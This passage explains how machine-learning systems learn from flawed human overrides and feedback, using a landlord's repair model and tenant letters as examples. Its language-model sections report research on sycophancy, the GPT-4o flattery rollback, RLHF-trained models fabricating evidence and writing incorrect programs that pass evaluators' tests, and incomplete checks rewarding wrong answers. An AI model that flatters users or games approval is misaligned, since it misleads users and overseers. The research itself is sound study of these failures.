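Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions before and after they see the model's prediction, for a random sample of patients. The difference shows how much the model changes their minds, and engineers can leave unreliable predictions out of the training data.

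If several people judge the same cases, a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 can estimate each person's error rates without a reference standard:

1. Take the majority answer to each case as provisionally correct.
2. Count how often each person makes each kind of error, judged against those answers.
3. Work out the most likely answers again, giving more weight to people who make fewer errors.
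4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

Suppose one person classifies leaks correctly 90% of the time and two others 60%, and urgent and routine leaks are equally common. If the first person says a leak is urgent and the others say it is routine, the odds that it is urgent are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or four to one, so the method overrules the majority.

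An ordinary override log isn't enough for this method, because it usually contains only one person's answer to each case. The method also assumes that people make errors independently. If two staff members learned the same false rule, they will keep agreeing, and the method may rate a third person, who is right, as unreliable. For the same reason, the model's output can't count as an independent vote if the staff saw it before answering.

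### Learning when to defer

A model can also learn to pass a case to a person instead of answering. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how to jointly train the model and the rule for passing cases on, using samples of the expert's decisions.

*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out the usual approach, which adds "defer" to the model's possible answers. The landlord's model would then choose between four priorities and "ask staff". In training, a wrong priority adds 1 to the loss. Deferring adds a penalty for the staff member's time, plus 1 if the staff member is wrong.

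In the earlier routing example, the model was wrong on 25% of vague messages, and staff who phoned the tenant were wrong on 15%. If a call counts as 0.05 of an error, deferring has an average loss of 0.20, which is below the model's 0.25, so the model should defer. If a call counts as 0.15 of an error, the loss from deferring rises to 0.30, and the model should answer.

This training needs both the staff's answer and the correct answer for many kinds of cases. The override log records the staff's answer only where they disagreed with the model. A system trained to predict overrides would learn when staff are likely to intervene, which in the landlord's case is often when the model is right. A random sample of cases in which staff give their answer before seeing the model's would show when they do better than the model.

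### Corrections to robots

Robotics researchers face similar choices when a person takes control from a robot. A robot that only copies demonstrations may drift into a situation that the demonstrator never encountered, and then make worse mistakes. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this by letting the robot act on its current program, asking an expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, and retraining with those answers added to the data. However, it treats the expert's answers as correct.

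*RLIF* (2023) learns from the expert's decision to intervene instead. Suppose a safety driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car and swerves too far. A system that copied the driver would learn to swerve too far. RLIF treats the intervention as a sign that something was going wrong, so the car learns to avoid what led to it. The expert therefore doesn't need to know the best action, but still has to step in at the right times. More than half of the landlord's overrides replaced correct outputs, so treating each one as a sign of trouble would often penalise the model when its output was right.

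A robot can also give less weight to a correction that doesn't fit any of the goals it has been given to choose from. Bobu and colleagues took this approach with a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). The robot checks how well any of the person's possible goals accounts for their push. If the person pushes the arm away from a laptop, but the possible goals involve only speed and height above the table, none of them explains the push well, so the robot learns little from it.

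This keeps the robot from drawing a false conclusion about speed or height, but it doesn't teach the robot about laptops. An engineer should look at the corrections the robot couldn't explain, because they may reveal something missing from its model. The landlord could do the same with overrides that no combination of the model's inputs seems to explain.

One person's bad corrections are hard to remove later. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studied robots that learn from several users in turn. Each user corrects a robot that earlier users have already changed, so even after one user's corrections are deleted, they still influence later users' corrections. Repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order worked better than mixing all the corrections together, but some influence could remain. When every user corrected the original robot, no user's corrections depended on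 anyone else's. The landlord could similarly collect a batch of overrides on one version of the model before retraining it.

### A test before deployment

Whichever method the landlord chooses, it can train several versions of the model from the same set of requests and compare them before using any. One version should be trained with the overrides as labels, one without the overridden cases, and one with the surveyors' answers. The comparison should include the current model, since retraining might not improve on it.

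The test needs new requests chosen at random from all those that arrive and labelled by surveyors who haven't seen any model's answer or the staff's decision. Scoring the versions against staff decisions would favour the one trained on overrides, because it would get credit for copying the staff's mistakes.

Suppose the surveyors label 2,000 requests. In 50 of them, only the model trained on overrides is right, and in 80, only the model trained without them is right. The paired test gives *z* = (50 − 80) / √(50 + 80) ≈ −2.6, which is good evidence that the overrides made the model worse. With 1,000 requests and half as many cases of each kind, *z* would be about −1.9, and the result could more easily be due to chance. As in the audit, the landlord should weight errors by how serious they are.

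When acting on a prediction changes the outcome, as can happen in a hospital, even a correct record of what happened can be misleading. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which hospitals or units use the model and comparing patients' outcomes. They also suggest training models to predict what would happen under a specified treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials.

A hospital can also run a new model without showing anyone its predictions. This gives a fair measure of its accuracy before deployment, but Adam and colleagues point out that it can't reveal a feedback loop, since nobody acts on the predictions. The hospital therefore has to repeat the comparison each time it retrains the model, using new cases that the model's predictions could not have affected.

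## When language models learn from flawed human feedback

Suppose the landlord also uses a language model to draft replies to tenants. Staff can edit a draft before sending it, give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two drafts. When staff override a repair priority, they pick one of four labels, but a letter has many acceptable versions. Developers therefore often train language models on comparisons between answers instead of on a single right answer.

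### From an edit to an update

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. A person compares two answers to the same request, and the developer records which one they preferred. An edit also produces such a preference pair, with the edited text as the preferred answer and the original draft as the rejected one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones.
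3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model can move from its original behaviour.

The second step normally uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answer A a score of *r*ᴀ and answer B a score of *r*ʙ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

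1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.1 means about 75%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the ideal result of the third step. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The number *β* measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores.

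Suppose a tenant asks how long the guarantee on her new boiler lasts. The contract says seven years. The model drafts "seven years" 80% of the time and "five years" the other 20%. A staff member remembers an old supplier's terms, confidently changes "seven" to "five", and sends the letter. The resulting preference pair marks the correct answer as rejected, with no sign that the staff member relied on memory.

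If colleagues make the same mistake, so that 75% of the comparisons favour "five years", the reward model will score the wrong answer 1.1 higher. The table shows how often the language model then gives that answer.

| Wrong answers before training | After a weak push (*β* = 1) | After a stronger push (*β* = 2) | After a very strong push (*β* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 95% |
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 45% |

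A quarter of the comparisons favoured the right answer, but after very strong optimisation the model gives it only 5% of the time. Shapira and colleagues point out that training changes little if the original model almost never gave the wrong answer, though the second row shows that strong enough optimisation can still make the model worse.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The boiler edit pushes the model in the same wrong direction under DPO.

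### Feedback that rewards agreement

People often rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. A model trained on such ratings can become sycophantic, meaning it endorses a user's beliefs even when they are wrong.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

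To see whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Each feature had a modest effect, at most about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

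The researchers then wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception, such as a popular myth about nutrition. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also preferred the explained correction less often as the misconceptions got harder.

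These sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each. The results therefore show what can happen when a capable model argues for a falsehood, but they don't measure how often raters make this mistake in ordinary work. They also suggest that if the landlord's staff must choose between a short correct draft and a fluent wrong one, the correct draft should include its reasons.

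Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and only some kinds increased during it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't show that preference training is the cause.

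A user's objection in a conversation works much like an override because it can replace the model's answer with the user's. Yao and colleagues found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the models that had received further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A mistaken user can therefore overturn even the answers the model was most likely to get right.

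Shapira and colleagues work out when preference training makes sycophancy worse. When training optimises only lightly for reward, agreement with false beliefs rises if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. In their experiments, such gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up tested. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. The penalty wouldn't fix the boiler example, where the wrong preference came from a staff member's memory rather than a tenant's opinion.

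### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

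Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial could not have corrected the bias in the ratings, because both measured what users liked.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

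### Approval without correctness

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and one on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

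Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
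|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence for them. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

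Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, their article in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. As a result, the language model could not learn to answer correctly.

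The three researchers reran the reading task with general preferences, using the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments, but they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

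In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend their design by replying that many companies also shorten text to save computing power, and that hiding the story imitates raters who have no time to read a long document. That fairly describes some workplaces, but it narrows the finding. The experiments are evidence that training on approval can produce persuasive errors when neither the model nor the rater has the facts, but they are weak evidence that ordinary preference training does so when both have them.

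### When a better model learns from a worse supervisor

People may also have to train a model on tasks where it is potentially more accurate than they are. Their mistakes don't necessarily bring it down to their level. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, with some errors.
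2. They trained a much larger model on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to show how well it could do.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(larger model trained on weak labels − small model) / (larger model trained on correct labels − small model).

If the three accuracies are 70%, 60% and 80%, the larger model has recovered half of the gap.

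On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. The larger model had already learned much of the relevant knowledge in its earlier training, so the labels mainly had to show it which task to perform. Goldberg's formulas were also more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, but only because they removed the inconsistency in the psychologists' judgments.

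The results were worse on other tasks. In chess puzzles, the larger model recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors, though it could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. It usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT answer people would prefer. This last result is the most worrying for preference training because reward models perform the same task.

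The larger model also copied some of its supervisor's errors. Its rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if it repeated some mistakes. Where the gap between the models was large, the larger model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point required the correct labels.

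Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the larger model for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With this change, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language tasks. The method had little effect or made results worse on some tasks, especially when the supervisor was almost as capable as the larger model.

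Surprisingly, larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. But human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may already be able to predict what a mistaken person would say. If the landlord's staff all follow the same false rule, the model may learn the rule instead of the truth, as a predictive model does with shared errors.

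*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The stronger model's accuracy depends largely on how accurate the supervisor is and how well the supervisor's confidence matches that accuracy. Too much training on the supervisor's labels makes the stronger model learn the supervisor's errors too.

### Edits of taste and edits of fact

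Research on learning from edits has mostly concerned edits that express a preference, rather than edits that change a fact. If a staff member shortens a chatty greeting in a letter because she prefers a plainer style, the letter is better by her own standard. But if she changes seven years to five, whether she is right depends on the contract.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learned a user's preferences without retraining the model. After each substantial edit, a language model wrote a short description of the preference behind it, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, the system found similar earlier documents and added their preference descriptions to the model's instructions.

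The researchers tested this on 200 documents per task, with GPT-4 playing a user whose taste depended on the type of document. The best versions reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. One version learned a single general preference from the first few documents and used it for the rest, and its summaries needed more editing than those produced with no learning. In a check with seven people, a majority preferred the new method's summaries to those of the best competing method in 73% of pairs.

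The amount of editing is a reasonable measure of taste but a poor measure of factual accuracy. Turning a paragraph into bullet points may change dozens of words, while changing "seven" to "five" changes one. A system that learns to reduce editing will therefore mostly learn style. Gao and colleagues' method has the advantage of storing what it learns as descriptions that people can read. If one read "boiler guarantees last five years", the landlord could delete it, whereas removing the same error from a retrained model is much harder.

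*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) does retrain the model. They point out that one edit gives three kinds of training data: the edited text can be a label to imitate, the two versions can form a preference pair, and the amount of editing can be a quantity to reduce. They tested the first two, alone and combined, with simulated users who corrected either everything they disliked or only some of it. The table shows how much editing a thorough user then had to do, relative to the draft's length.

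| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Learn from preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

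Imitation worked best when the edits were thorough, because a partly corrected draft is a poor example to copy. A preference pair only requires the edited version to be better than the original. The last method tried all three trained models on new documents and increasingly used whichever model's drafts needed the least editing. It was never far behind the best method on any of the four sets of edits.

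All the methods in the table depend on users' edits usually improving the text. That is nearly always true when the edits are about taste. It is false in the boiler example, where staff change the right answer into the wrong one more often than the reverse, so a model trained with any of these methods would learn the mistake.

Many real edits mix the two kinds. If the staff member improves the tone of a letter but gets the guarantee wrong, a single preference pair marks both changes as improvements. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to mark the phrases they liked and disliked and say why. A model then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, and each rewrite produced a preference pair. Training on these pairs worked better than training on choices between whole answers. Separate pairs would also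 let the landlord keep the change of tone and check the change of fact.

### Getting more reliable feedback

Developers can reward correctness directly when a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program against tests or using a proof checker to verify each step of a mathematical proof. But an incomplete check can reward wrong answers. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' experiment had 34 tests on average, but the reward used only two, and the trained model produced wrong programs that passed simple tests. A proof checker can likewise confirm a valid proof of the wrong statement.

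AI can help people rate a language model's answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses showing raters an AI-written critique of each answer. It warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, which would remove the benefit of asking them.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts, but that they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing people only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A staff member checking the boiler letter should therefore see the relevant clause of the contract rather than a message that the draft is probably correct.

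The test on 122 low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows why the verdict is risky. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model's first choice was right. Where that choice was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and could be due to chance. These figures imply an overall gain of about ten points, so the help was worthwhile on average, but most of the gain came from cases where the model needed no correction.

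A developer can also send some items to people and others to an AI rater. Jain and colleagues found that choosing between human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead send the reward model's uncertain cases to a stronger AI model that reasons before it judges. The stronger model handles unfamiliar answers better than the reward model but costs too much to use on everything.

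As with the landlord's vague messages, people should get the uncertain items only if they do better on them than the model. The model was right on 38% of the 122 low-confidence questions, so people would need to be right more often than that. An AI rater trained on human preferences may also share people's bias towards agreeable answers, in which case agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

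For the landlord's letters, the best source of feedback depends on what the staff member changed.

| Staff edit | How to check it | What to use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens a chatty greeting | No check needed if it fits the landlord's house style | The edit, as a preference pair |
| Changes a guarantee from seven years to five | Compare it with the contract | The contract's answer |
| Adds something the tenant said on the phone | A second person reads the call notes | The edit and the call notes together, if they match |

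The call notes belong in the training data because the original draft may have been the best answer possible without them. If the landlord trains on the edit alone, the model may learn to invent details of phone calls it has no record of.
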